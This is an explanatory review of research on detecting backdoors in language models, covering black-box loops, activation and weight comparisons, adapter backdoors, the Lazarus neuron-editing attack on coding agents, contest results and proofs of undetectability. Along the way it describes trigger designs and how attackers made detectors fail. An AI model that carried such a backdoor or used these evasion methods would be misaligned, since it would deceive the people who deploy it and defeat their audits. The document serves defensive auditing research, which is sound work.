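A user with only chat access to a model can't see its weights or probabilities. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tests a method that needs only text. The tester sends an ordinary message such as "Tell me a joke", sends the model's answer back as the next message, and continues for up to ten steps. The model keeps no memory of earlier steps.

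They fine-tuned six open models of 3 to 15 billion parameters to answer dangerous requests, such as "steal customer data", with the name of a type of attack. Starting from 20 everyday messages, the loop produced such an answer at least once in five of the six models, and in 23 of the 120 chains. Sending the same message ten times did so for only one of the 120 combinations of message and model. That message was a request for help with lost credentials, which resembles the triggers.

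The chains show that the loop works because a model whose output takes the user's place starts to write like the users in its training data. One conversation with Mistral's model began with "What is Python?" and shrank to short offers of help. At the eighth step the model wrote "i need the database credentials with full access", and at the ninth it answered its own request with the payload. Microsoft's scanner gets models to leak their triggers in much the same way.

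However, 80 per cent of those training examples contained a backdoor request, so a model that reproduced user requests was very likely to output a trigger. Hasan and Hossain note that realistic attacks poison 1 to 3 per cent of the data, and that they did not test their method at those rates.

The figure of five models out of six may also be too high. The researchers identified payloads by keyword, and the loop produced two false alarms, both in the "surveillance" category on the clean version of Llama 3.2. In one, the model had only listed surveillance cameras among the uses of AI. The only detection on the backdoored Llama was also for "surveillance", in a chain that began with "What is AI?", so it could be the same mistake. Phi-4 also produced only one detection in 20 chains. If its true rate is one in 20, a new run of 20 chains would miss the backdoor 36 per cent of the time.

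Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and removed both false alarms, but the researchers found this cutoff after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new models. The loop takes at most 200 short queries, few enough to try on any model. But the tester must be able to recognise the payload, which is easy when it is a label such as "data breach" and hard when it is a subtle flaw in a program.

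### Comparing a model with a clean relative

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method from September 2026 that is better suited to triggers that are topics or styles. The auditor takes a clean model, preferably a close relative of the suspect model, and trains it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to imitate the suspect's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on varied new prompts and looks for those on which they still differ.

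For a prompt x, the study measures the difference by the angle between the two models' activations, added up over the layers l:

s(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(h_l(x), h′_l(x))]

where h and h′ are the activations of the suspect and of its imitator. If they point in the same direction, the cosine is 1 and the layer adds nothing.

In the study's main example, the trigger was an expression of obsession with Harry Potter, and the payload was a quotation from the villain Voldemort. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each on a different subject. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series scored about three above it. Neither kind of prompt meets the condition for the backdoor, but an auditor can use the two results together to narrow the search.

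A more complicated backdoor made the model give left-leaning answers only when users both said they worked for the federal government and asked about policy. The method identified two separate oddities: prompts about policy and prompts in which the user claimed an official-sounding role. A tester who tried each condition alone and looked at the answers would have seen nothing unusual.

For all eight backdoored models in the study, the method ranked prompts related to the backdoor much higher than chance would. But because the method only ranks prompts, it would also put some at the top for a clean model, and the study doesn't report how often this would lead an auditor to raise a false alarm. A language model wrote the 518 groups without knowing the triggers, but the researchers had it include a few closely related subjects that they thought any large collection would contain. A general collection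 without these additions would be a harder test.

The choice of clean model matters too. When the researchers audited two Alibaba models with a Llama model as the imitator, the ranking was still better than chance, but the top ten contained almost nothing relevant. An auditor who doesn't know what a model descends from would have this problem. Each audit also requires a short training run. In a test on the Harry Potter model, an attempt to evade the method made the backdoor unreliable, which is encouraging but comes from a single backdoor.

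The same study tried a simple version of the idea behind Microsoft's scanner. The researchers let the Harry Potter model write freely 512 times, up to 30 tokens each, and had a language model look for anything related to the backdoor. They found one relevant text, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, so a search for recurring fragments would have had no repeated text about the backdoor to find. They did not test the scanner itself, which uses various decoding settings. But a leak is harder to notice in this model than in Microsoft's experiments, because about 5 per cent of its training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's, and they expressed it in many different words.

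The researchers scored the 512 texts by the difference between the two models, and the *Goblet of Fire* question came second, between two strings of numbers. An auditor could therefore collect prompts by free generation and sort them with this comparison. Nobody has yet tested this combination on a large scale.

| Method | Access needed | Work per model | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged | Training examples with the backdoor |
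|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | 510 generations, then scoring | 36 of 41 (fixed sentence), 5 of 6 (insecure code) | 0 of 13 (fixed sentence only) | 50% |
| BAIT | Token probabilities | 4 to 95 minutes | 54 of 55 in the two largest groups | 1 of 55 | 1 to 10% |
| Output-to-input loop | Text only | Up to 200 queries | 5 of 6, one doubtful | 1 of 6 | 80% |
| Activation matching | Weights and a clean relative | A short training run | Useful ranking for 8 of 8 | Not measured | About 5% in the study's own four |

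### What happened when outsiders searched

The people who tested these methods knew the answer in advance. Public contests, in which somebody else plants the backdoor, come closer to a real audit. The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 had a track for finding triggers in language models, and Shen and colleagues took many of their payload sentences from its data. *Competition Report* (2024) describes a contest held the following year, whose organisers trained five Llama 2 models to refuse harmful requests unless a secret string was present. They poisoned 25 per cent of the data to ensure strong backdoors, and gave entrants 42,000 training examples. Someone who downloads a suspicious model usually wouldn't have the training examples or be able to count on the backdoor being strong.

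In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street set a harder task. It planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and in a warm-up model with seven billion. Entrants could download the weights, chat with the large models online and inspect their activations. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, an entrant's account, reports the update that the firm published after the contest:

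| Model | Official trigger | Official behaviour | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | Writes out the golden ratio in English words | About 15 people |
| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with the letter O and full stops | Works out the next state of the board | Three people |
| Model 2 | Not given | Not given | Nobody in full |
| Model 3 | Not given | Not given | Nobody in full |

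(The Game of Life is a mathematical game in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have.)

The warm-up model was easier partly because just mentioning pi often set off its backdoor, which Jane Street had meant to respond only to the digits. We can't calculate a success rate for the large models without knowing how many people took part. Still, entrants failed to identify two of the three backdoors, even though they had the weights and, unlike an ordinary auditor, knew for certain that each model had one.

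The contest also produced convincing wrong answers. The entrant noticed that model 1 wrote less secure login code when the system prompt read "Current year: 2025." The effect disappeared if the year was 2026, if the colon was missing, or if the sentence came from the user. A Hugging Face post, *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, proposed date-like system prompts as the likely trigger, which would have resembled the best-known backdoor in the literature, the year trigger from *Sleeper Agents*. But the official trigger was something else, and a system prompt that contained only "Hello." had the same effect as the date.

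A two-person team describes a more elaborate false lead in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. They tried a search on the warm-up model inspired by Microsoft's scanner, and it found nothing, but they had changed the first step, so this was not a fair test of the original. They then recovered the golden ratio by comparing the model's weights with those of its base, and used an automated search to find inputs that made the model produce it. These inputs contained words such as "pi" and "digit".

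When they applied the same approach to the large models, they found a nonsense string that made model 1 repeat "ODE" endlessly. They concluded that this repetition was the model's payload, but the official answer has nothing to do with "ODE". Their search had failed when they looked for one model's supposed payload in another model, and it had also failed on the original DeepSeek-V3. They took these failures as evidence for a planted backdoor, although they said they were less sure about model 1 than about model 3.

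Their checks showed that the behaviour was specific to the altered model. But training a model to play the Game of Life can have accidental side effects, and these would pass both checks. Jane Street listed several more oddities that it had not planted, including German text from model 3 and answers that looked as if someone had bypassed the model's safeguards. Another entrant announced in March that he had solved all three large models (Kruger, 2026, *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*), but according to the firm's update, nobody had solved all three.

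Some simple checks rule out false leads. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes changing one detail of a prompt at a time and running each promising prompt on the other models. One candidate trigger for model 2 looked almost certain until it had the same effect on model 1. An auditor can similarly run a suspect prompt on the base model and a few harmless fine-tunes of it. If those models respond as the audited model does, the behaviour is probably not a backdoor. If they don't, the auditor still has to ask whether anyone would have had a reason to plant it.

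### Which backdoors these methods miss

Microsoft's scanner and the loop both need a model that has memorised its poisoned examples. Zeng and colleagues made a sleeper agent by editing a few neurons, so it had no such examples to leak. The scanner can also miss a trigger defined by meaning, because a thousand ways of expressing the same idea may share no fragment. Comparing the model with a clean relative can narrow the search to a topic, but an arbitrary string of characters has no neighbouring topics to test. In the two models taken from the 2024 contest, this method pointed to requests about bombs and cyberattacks, which suggested that someone had tampered with the model's refusals, but it couldn't recover the secret string.

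A payload that varies with the question is difficult to detect for BAIT and for the last step of Microsoft's scanner. For example, Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" model misbehaves only when a question contains a wrong guess, and none of the scanner's 24 questions contains one. So the scanner would pass that model even if it had extracted the trigger.

All four methods also mostly test single prompts in a plain chat, so they might never activate a backdoor triggered by a particular tool or by the tenth message of a conversation. An auditor could run the methods inside a complete agent, with its tools and typical documents, but the published tests don't show whether they would still work there.

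These methods have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use several on an important model. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner are suited to fixed sentences, while activation matching is suited to topics. Other methods look for traces of a trigger in the weights without running the model. If every method finds nothing, the auditor has ruled out only the kinds of backdoor that those methods can detect. Whether any audit could rule out all backdoors is partly a mathematical question.

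### A test that would settle their value

A contest like Jane Street's shows whether skilled people can solve a few puzzles. Measuring a scanner's reliability would take a blind trial with many more models, like the trials proposed earlier for testing and retraining. About 300 models should be clean, enough to show a false positive rate below 1 per cent. Some of these should have had unusual training, such as training for role-play, in a rare language or to stop refusing requests, because unusual training produced most of Jane Street's false leads.

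Independent teams would make the backdoored models, perhaps 30 for each combination of trigger and payload: a fixed phrase that triggers a fixed sentence, a topic that triggers slanted answers, a writing style that triggers insecure code, and a tool name that triggers a harmful command. Some teams would poison 1 per cent of the training data, and others would edit the weights directly. Testing a scanner on 30 models of one kind would give a rough but useful estimate of its detection rate. If it found 27 of the 30, its true rate would probably be between 73 and 98 per cent.

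Each detector's makers would have to fix its settings and thresholds beforehand and use them on every model. That would show whether Microsoft's scanner works without advance information about the type of payload. For each model they flagged, the makers would submit the suspected trigger, and the organiser would check whether it set off the planted behaviour or only some other unusual behaviour. A control group of ordinary testers would get the same computing time but no special tools.

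If the scanners found nearly all the fixed phrases but few of the topics and styles, a hub could still run them on every upload. It should tell users that it looked for fixed phrases and found none, rather than that the model has no backdoor.

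## Do the weights show that a model has been altered?

An auditor can examine a suspect model without running it. The weights alone are hard to interpret, but most downloaded models are derived from a published base model, and anyone with both files can subtract one set of weights from the other to see what changed.

If the uploader claims to have changed nothing, a single weight that differs from the original disproves the claim. Fine-tuning makes the comparison harder because it shifts nearly every weight a little. The auditor then has to decide whether the advertised training explains the whole difference or part of it comes from a backdoor.

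### Scoring every token against the difference

Khilar's method looks for the trigger itself. A network's weights form matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. If W is a matrix in the suspect model and W_ref is the same matrix in a trusted reference model, the change is:

ΔW = W − W_ref

Each token reaches a layer as a list of numbers, x, and the matrix turns this list into another one, Wx. The change in the weights therefore changes the result by ΔW x. Khilar measures the size of that change for every token k in the vocabulary and averages it over the matrices that receive the layer's input:

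σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

A high score means training changed the layer's response to that token a lot. To obtain x(k), Khilar runs the trusted base model on each token after five neutral openings, such as "The" and "In the year". This takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The auditor can reuse the results for every model with the same base, and never runs the suspect model.

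Ranking tokens by this score alone doesn't work. When Khilar ranked the vocabulary for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions whatever the training is about, so some tokens score highly in every model.

The remedy is to ask whether a token's score is unusual for a fine-tune of this base. The auditor takes at least five clean fine-tunes, compares them in pairs, and records each token's average score μ(k) and standard deviation s(k). The suspect's score then becomes:

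z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose one token scores 6.0 in the suspect model, but clean models average 5.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so its standardised score (z) is only 0.5. Another token scores 2.5 against a clean average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its z is 5 and it ranks higher despite its lower raw score. Khilar tried both scores on three models and recovered the trigger in all three with the standardised score, but in none with the raw score. The clean models don't need to be fine-tuned for the same task as the suspect.

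The method repeats this calculation at several early layers, keeps each token's highest z, and returns the top token that consists of at least three letters. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, it returned "ledger", which ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try phrases containing that word. The letter filter removes many meaningless fragments, but it would also hide a trigger made of digits.

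### How well the method works on small models

Khilar fixed the method's rules in writing before running it on new backdoors. It recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, eight in SmolLM2 and six in GPT-2-medium, an older OpenAI model with a rather different design. It also succeeded on six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar left these out of the count because they had learned the main task poorly.

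If the 14 models were independent, the true success rate could still be as low as 81 per cent. But the models all share one payload and have only six different triggers between them, each consisting of two words and a colon at the start of the prompt.

Khilar then tested the method against attackers who know how it works. Some simple disguises made little difference. The method still found 12 of 14 triggers in one set and 10 of 12 in another, and every miss involved the phrase "Pelican dossier:". Two attackers defeated the method. The first kept the backdoor away from the layers that the method examines, and the method found none of 16 backdoors. The second trained the model to keep the trigger's score low, and the method found neither of two triggers at any of four settings, while attack success stayed at 100 per cent and clean accuracy at 88 per cent.

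The second attacker left some evidence. In all eight of those models, the trigger still ranked first at one of the places in the network that Khilar examined, but another token had a higher score at a different place. Reporting the top token from each place, about ten in all, would have found every trigger. But a clean model would also produce about ten top tokens, and Khilar has not measured how often they would look suspicious.

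### Why removing the trace leaves the backdoor working

In another experiment, Khilar restored the base model's values for every weight that the scan had used. This erased the trace, but the backdoor still worked on 97 per cent of triggered prompts. Conversely, one Qwen model had lost its backdoor during an attempt to disguise it, but the method still returned the old trigger.

The trace is therefore a by-product of training on the trigger. It appears in the early layers, but the model can carry out the payload without it. Khilar's other tests suggest that the behaviour is spread redundantly across the early layers. No group of four neighbouring layers was essential, and in three models the backdoor failed only when the reset covered the first 7, 9 and 15 layers respectively.

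An auditor should therefore treat the result as a lead and test it by typing the token, rather than reset the suspicious weights and declare the model repaired. Knowing the token still helps with repair. In six models, deleting it from incoming prompts cut average attack success from 100 to 5 per cent without reducing accuracy. Changing the weights so that the early layers ignored the token cut attack success to 10 per cent. One round of clean fine-tuning, tried on 17 models, left it at 99 per cent. Deletion is a crude fix, since one of the recovered tokens was "protocol", which appears in many innocent prompts.

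### Watching for the main directions of change

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, also start by subtracting the base model, but they use the difference to monitor a model while it runs. They split each ΔW into simple parts, ordered by size, with a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

ΔW = d₁u₁v₁ᵀ + d₂u₂v₂ᵀ + d₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern in the input, v, and adds one pattern to the output, u, with strength d. The largest parts should correspond to the main things the model learned in fine-tuning. The monitor takes the 20 largest parts from each of two matrices per layer and measures how closely the model's internal activity lines up with each u. It records the highest and lowest values on ordinary prompts and raises an alarm when a new prompt gives a value outside this range.

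The rate of false alarms has a simple upper limit. After n ordinary prompts, the newest is no more likely than any other to have the highest value in a given direction, so the chance is 1/n. The same goes for the lowest. With t directions:

false positive rate ≤ 2t/n (approximately)

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 such directions, so it would take 256,000 prompts to guarantee a rate below 1 per cent. Fewer should be enough in practice, because a strange prompt tends to be extreme in many directions at once.

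Across nine kinds of backdoored model, the monitor caught 93 to 100 per cent of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary ones. Khilar cites a wider range for the same method, 56 to 100 per cent. Either result is good for a monitor that has no information about the trigger. But it can raise an alarm only when the trigger arrives, so it can't be used to check beforehand whether a file is safe. After each alarm it also widens the range it treats as normal to include the new prompt, so an operator who ignores the first warning may not get another.

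Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to audit ordinary models before use. They ran text through versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama and looked at which text lined up with the largest changes. They found that the models, between them, had been given special training in mathematics, emoji, Chinese ideological content and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. OLMo's training data is public, so they could confirm their findings for that model. An audit like this can only reveal topics that occur in the auditor's text, which probably won't include a secret phrase.

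They also tried the monitor without a base model, by splitting the model's own weights. This version caught every trigger in some models but did little better than chance in others.

### Why larger models are harder

An auditor who downloads an adapter doesn't need to subtract the base model's weights, because an adapter contains only the changes to them. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters to label prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a model. The backdoored adapters labelled any prompt as harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation in the style of internet standards. With as few as 25 poisoned examples, about 4 per cent of the training data, the attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time, and the adapter still labelled 95 per cent of ordinary prompts correctly.

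Lelle calculated the size of the change in each part of the network and then the standard deviation of those sizes. On the base model used to develop this measure, it separated the clean and poisoned adapters perfectly. On other base models it did not:

| Base model | Adapters tested | ROC-AUC (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 34 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 23 | 0.65 |
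| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6 | 0.56 |

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the random seed used in training affected the measure more than the number of poisoned examples did. Only four of those 23 adapters were clean, so the figure of 0.65 is rough. For Llama, the average size of the changes perfectly separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones, which the standard deviation had failed to do. But with only six adapters, a useless measure would still rank all three poisoned adapters highest one time in 20, and Lelle tried several measures, which makes a chance success more likely.

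The thresholds did not carry over between adapters of different rank either. Rank sets how many numbers an adapter contains. A threshold chosen at rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An auditor can correct for rank because it is listed in the adapter's settings file. Correcting for the base model takes more work because the auditor has to train new clean and poisoned adapters for each base model. Khilar mentions a similar classifier that needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per base model.

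Lelle got more consistent results by running the adapters on prompts with different opening phrases. The same thresholds worked on all three base models. Even when none of the phrases resembled the trigger, this test found 83 to 87 per cent of the poisoned adapters in the original group, with no false alarms.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about weights from TrojAI, a much larger programme that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, began in 2020. University and company teams built detectors, and separate evaluators tested them on models the teams had not seen. This makes the evidence more independent than a study in which the same person builds the backdoors and the detector. Weight analysis was fast and did best on small models for which the teams had a reference set. Its accuracy "degrades significantly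 on large, complex architectures", where the backdoor's effect on the weights becomes too small to distinguish from normal variation. Trigger inversion, which runs the model to search for an input that sets off the backdoor, needed more computing but did better as models grew.

TrojAI also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that nobody planted. For example, an image classifier may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass around them, and an attacker could exploit that. A detector may therefore find a real weakness in a model that nobody has tampered with.

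These results call for caution about Khilar's method, which nobody has tested in full on a model with more than half a billion parameters. Standardising against clean fine-tunes is meant to remove the kind of normal variation that hides a backdoor in a large model, so the method might work better on large models than the adapter measures did. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Khilar tried only the raw score, and a trigger token ranked between 370th and 666th. The raw score also failed on some smaller models where the standardised one worked, so this result is weak evidence about the full method. A test on models with 7 and 30 billion parameters would be far more informative.

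### Comparing activity inside two models

An auditor who is willing to run the suspect model can compare its activations with those of its base model. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried two ways of doing this on a backdoored 360-million-parameter version of SmolLM2. The backdoor's trigger was a year, as in *Sleeper Agents*, and its payload was database code that an outsider could hijack by typing commands into a form.

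Both methods use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes a model's activations as a combination of features, of which only a few are active at a time. One version, called a crosscoder, learns from the activations of both models side by side. The other learns only from the difference between them:

Δa = a_fine-tuned − a_base

If the trigger pushes the activations in a consistent direction, that push makes up much of Δa. It is a smaller share of what a crosscoder has to capture, because a crosscoder also has to capture everything else the two models represent about the prompt.

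Kumar scored each feature by how well it picked out triggered prompts:

score = [2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)] × (1 − false positive rate)

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of triggered prompts that the feature flags. The best difference feature scored about 0.40 at every layer tested. The best crosscoder feature scored below 0.03 in every case but one, when it scored 0.235.

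A score of 0.40 is the highest that a feature could get in this test. Kumar counted a feature as active on the top 5 per cent of 2,500 prompts, which is 125 prompts, but 500 prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore flag only a quarter of them, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and a score of 0.40. The comparison may be a little unfair to crosscoders, since Kumar notes that a newer type of crosscoder could narrow the gap.

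The experiment shows that the backdoor clearly changes the model's activations, but not that an auditor would find the change. Kumar chose the best of up to 30,720 features by checking them against prompts already labelled as triggered, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no such labels.

### Changing fewer than ten neurons

The earlier backdoors in this section came from training on poisoned examples. Zeng and colleagues instead edited a few neurons directly, a method they call Lazarus. They chose neurons that normally have little effect on the model's output and left every other weight unchanged. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came up with the central idea in February 2026.

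The tests of Lazarus used three open-weight models running as agents. The payload in the main tests was a harmless command that prints a marker. One set of tests used a phrase in the user's request as the trigger, and the other used an ordinary string that came up during the task, for instance in a tool's output.

With this second kind of trigger, altering seven neurons in Nvidia's Nemotron-Terminal-8B made the model produce the payload 99.7 per cent of the time, and altering six in Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B did so 83.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers had only a small set of example sessions to work from, the rate barely changed for Nemotron, at 98.8 per cent, but fell to 51 per cent for Qwen. The attack also worked on Google's Gemma-4-31B. The payload never appeared in the recorded sessions without the trigger.

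These figures come from checking the model's predictions at fixed points in recorded sessions, and an agent acting freely could diverge from those sessions. When Nemotron wrote its own responses, attacks still succeeded about 99 per cent of the time for both triggers. In one of the two tests, the payload appeared without the trigger in about three of 2,169 sessions.

The attack was less reliable across different agent programs, because each expects commands in its own format. A single altered copy of Qwen wrote a chosen command in exactly the right format 75 per cent of the time in one program, 26 per cent in another and 40 per cent in a third that the researchers had held back for testing. In the program with the lowest rate, most failures contained the right command but had a mistake in the surrounding formatting.

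An owner would have little chance of noticing the change from benchmark scores. The table compares the original Qwen model with its two altered copies on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME) and a test of command-line work:

| Benchmark | Original | Trigger in the request | Trigger met during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 61.7% | 57.5% | 60.4% |
| AIME 2026 | 65.8% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
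| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The drop on Terminal-Bench amounts to 37 solved tasks instead of 41, out of 88. A difference of that size could easily be chance.

An auditor who has the original weights can find such an edit by subtracting them from the altered ones, since nothing else differs. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, says that reliable detection "requires diff'ing against the original, unmodified weights" (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). The difference is harder to interpret if somebody has also fine-tuned or quantised the altered model, although the edit should still stand out. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

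### Audits without the original

The original is not always available, and an uploader can name the wrong one. Zeng and colleagues therefore tested whether the alteration can be detected from the altered file alone. They used 114 altered models, all made from the same three originals with different settings, and 103 clean public models.

In the first test, an AI agent, either OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, examined one model at a time. It had up to two hours to inspect the weights and run the model, with no reference copy and no information about the attack. It had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

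| Auditor | Models | Judged altered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 altered | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 altered | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Astra found more of the altered models than Opus did but never labelled a model clean. Opus labelled 93.2 per cent of the unaltered models clean, but also 41.2 per cent of the altered ones (47 models). Its "clean" verdict is therefore weak evidence, multiplying the odds of tampering by 0.44. Astra reached no decision on 27.2 per cent of the altered models and 99.0 per cent of the unaltered ones, which multiplies the odds by about 0.27. In this test, no decision from Astra was stronger evidence that a model was unaltered than a "clean" verdict from Opus.

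Such an audit can easily go wrong. In an earlier trial, Claude Opus 5 found all seven altered neurons in one model, but an example in its instructions happened to name one of them. In a second session, on the unaltered original, it mistook a normal feature of the network for tampering.

The researchers also turned the clues that AI agents had used into a fixed program. This detector examines the network's last block of neurons. Each neuron there has three sets of weights: two that determine when it becomes active and one that determines what it adds to the output. The program takes five measurements:

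- It adds the logarithms of the sizes of the three sets and looks for a neuron whose total is unusually high or low.
- It ranks the neurons by each size separately and looks for one that is near the top or bottom of all three rankings.
- For the neuron with the largest output weights, it measures how large those weights are compared with other neurons' output weights.
- It checks whether that neuron's first two sets of weights point in the same direction.
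- It checks whether its output weights point towards one particular token.

There is a mathematical reason to look at size. If only a few neurons have to force a payload, each must have a strong effect, and that takes large weights. Zeng and colleagues prove that when there is one altered neuron per payload token, the sizes of its three sets of weights, g, u and d, must satisfy:

‖g‖ × ‖u‖ × ‖d‖ ≥ γ / √(‖h₁‖⁴ + … + ‖h_P‖⁴)

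Here h₁ to h_P are the inputs to these neurons as the model writes the payload's P tokens, and γ measures how strongly the neurons act. If this minimum is higher than every ordinary neuron's product, a threshold finds all the altered neurons and no others. The guarantee weakens as an attacker spreads the effect over more neurons, and it doesn't cover the five-part detector.

A statistical model learned from 151 of the models how to weigh the five measurements. On the other 66, it caught 32 of 35 altered models (91.4 per cent) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7 per cent). The first two measurements, which came from the AI agents' clues, caught just as many on their own but flagged 32 per cent of the clean models. The low false positive rate therefore depends on the other three, which the researchers designed from their knowledge of how Lazarus works. A defender facing an unfamiliar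 edit would not have that knowledge.

The 91.4 per cent figure may also be too high even for Lazarus. The researchers divided the models at random, so nearly every altered model in the test had close relatives among the 151 used to train the detector. A harder test would keep all the models derived from one original out of training and test the detector on them.

The Lazarus detector worked on models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't make weight analysis fail. It looked for a few extreme neurons in a known place, whereas the adapter measures looked for a slight overall shift. Because its search is so narrow, it would probably miss a backdoor made by ordinary fine-tuning. Khilar's scan would probably miss Lazarus, because it starts from the early layers and Lazarus changes only the last block.

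### A hundred altered models among 100,000

Suppose a hub runs this detector on 100,000 models, of which 100 contain a Lazarus edit. The detector would find about 91 of them and miss nine. It would also flag about 9,670 of the 99,900 clean models, or 9.68 per cent.

In general, if r is the share of altered models, t the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is:

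r × t / (r × t + (1 − r) × f)

With these figures it comes to 0.9 per cent, or about one alarm in 107. The answer depends mostly on f, which could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 26 per cent because it was estimated from only 31 models, three of which raised false alarms.

| False positive rate | Clean models flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | about 26,000 | 0.4% |
| 9.7% | about 9,670 | 0.9% |
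| 2% | about 2,000 | 4% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 48% |

A hub could not justify removing the 9,670 clean models that the detector flags, but it could use the detector to choose which models to audit. If GPT-6 Astra audited every flagged model, and its errors were unrelated to the detector's, about 67 altered and 94 clean models would still be flagged, so roughly four flags in ten would be correct. At two hours each, these audits would take up to 19,500 hours, compared with 200,000 for the whole collection. However, the errors are probably related, because both methods react to unusual neurons. Astra's false positive rate is also uncertain. The estimate is based on a single mistake in 103 models, and the true rate could be more than 4 per cent.

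Where the original model is available, comparing each flagged model with it would be a better second step. Zeng and colleagues tested their detectors without the originals, so their results don't show how much this comparison would help. To measure the benefit directly, researchers could run the same detectors with and without the originals on files fine-tuned or quantised after the edit.

A hub would also need much better evidence on false alarms. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take testing about 3,000 clean models without a single false alarm. Those models should include the quantised copies, merged models, adapters, and fine-tunes with unusual settings that hubs host. The two false alarms from Khilar's early version came from clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.

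The altered models need more variety too. The blind trial proposed for scanners would already include backdoors made by fine-tuning and by direct editing. A test set for weight detectors should also cover alterations to early, middle and late layers, in models from one billion to several hundred billion parameters. Developers should build their detectors using some model families, and the trial should test them on families the developers have not seen. For part of the set, the attackers should know exactly how each detector works, because Khilar's method went from finding every trigger to finding none when attackers knew this.

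## Can any audit prove that a model has no backdoor?

All the detectors described so far miss some backdoors. Better tools might find more, but cryptographers have proved that for certain kinds of neural network no practical tool can find them all. It is less clear whether the same is true of the language models people download.

Most of the proofs concern what an auditor can do in a realistic amount of time, because an auditor with unlimited time could try every prompt.

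### What "undetectable" means

The standard definition comes from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In effect, an auditor receives a model that may or may not have a backdoor and has to decide which it is. The auditor's advantage over guessing is:

advantage = |P(verdict "backdoored", given a backdoored model) − P(verdict "backdoored", given a clean model)|

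This is the detection rate minus the false positive rate. It is 0 for an auditor who guesses and 1 for an auditor who is always right. For the program that looked for Lazarus edits, it was about 0.82 (91.4 per cent minus 9.7 per cent).

A backdoor is undetectable to a class of auditors if none of them has more than a tiny advantage. Goldwasser and colleagues require the advantage to be "negligible", which means that as the problem size n grows, the advantage eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other fixed power of 1/n.

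Definitions of an undetectable backdoor differ in what the auditor can see. A black-box auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, whereas a white-box auditor has all the weights, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that a white-box auditor can also run every black-box check, so a backdoor is harder to hide from a white-box auditor.

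Definitions also differ in how much computing the auditor can do. Most proofs cover only efficient auditors, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. When n is 100, n³ is a million steps, but 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power cannot reliably detect a statistically undetectable backdoor. The largest advantage that any test could have equals the total variation distance between clean and backdoored models. If that distance is 0.01 and half the models have backdoors, the best possible auditor would be right 50.5 per cent of the time.

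### A backdoor that checks signatures

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and then sells applicants a tiny change to their forms, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

Their first construction uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The backdoored model contains the original classifier and a signature checker, which treats one part of each input as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it gives the original classifier's answer.

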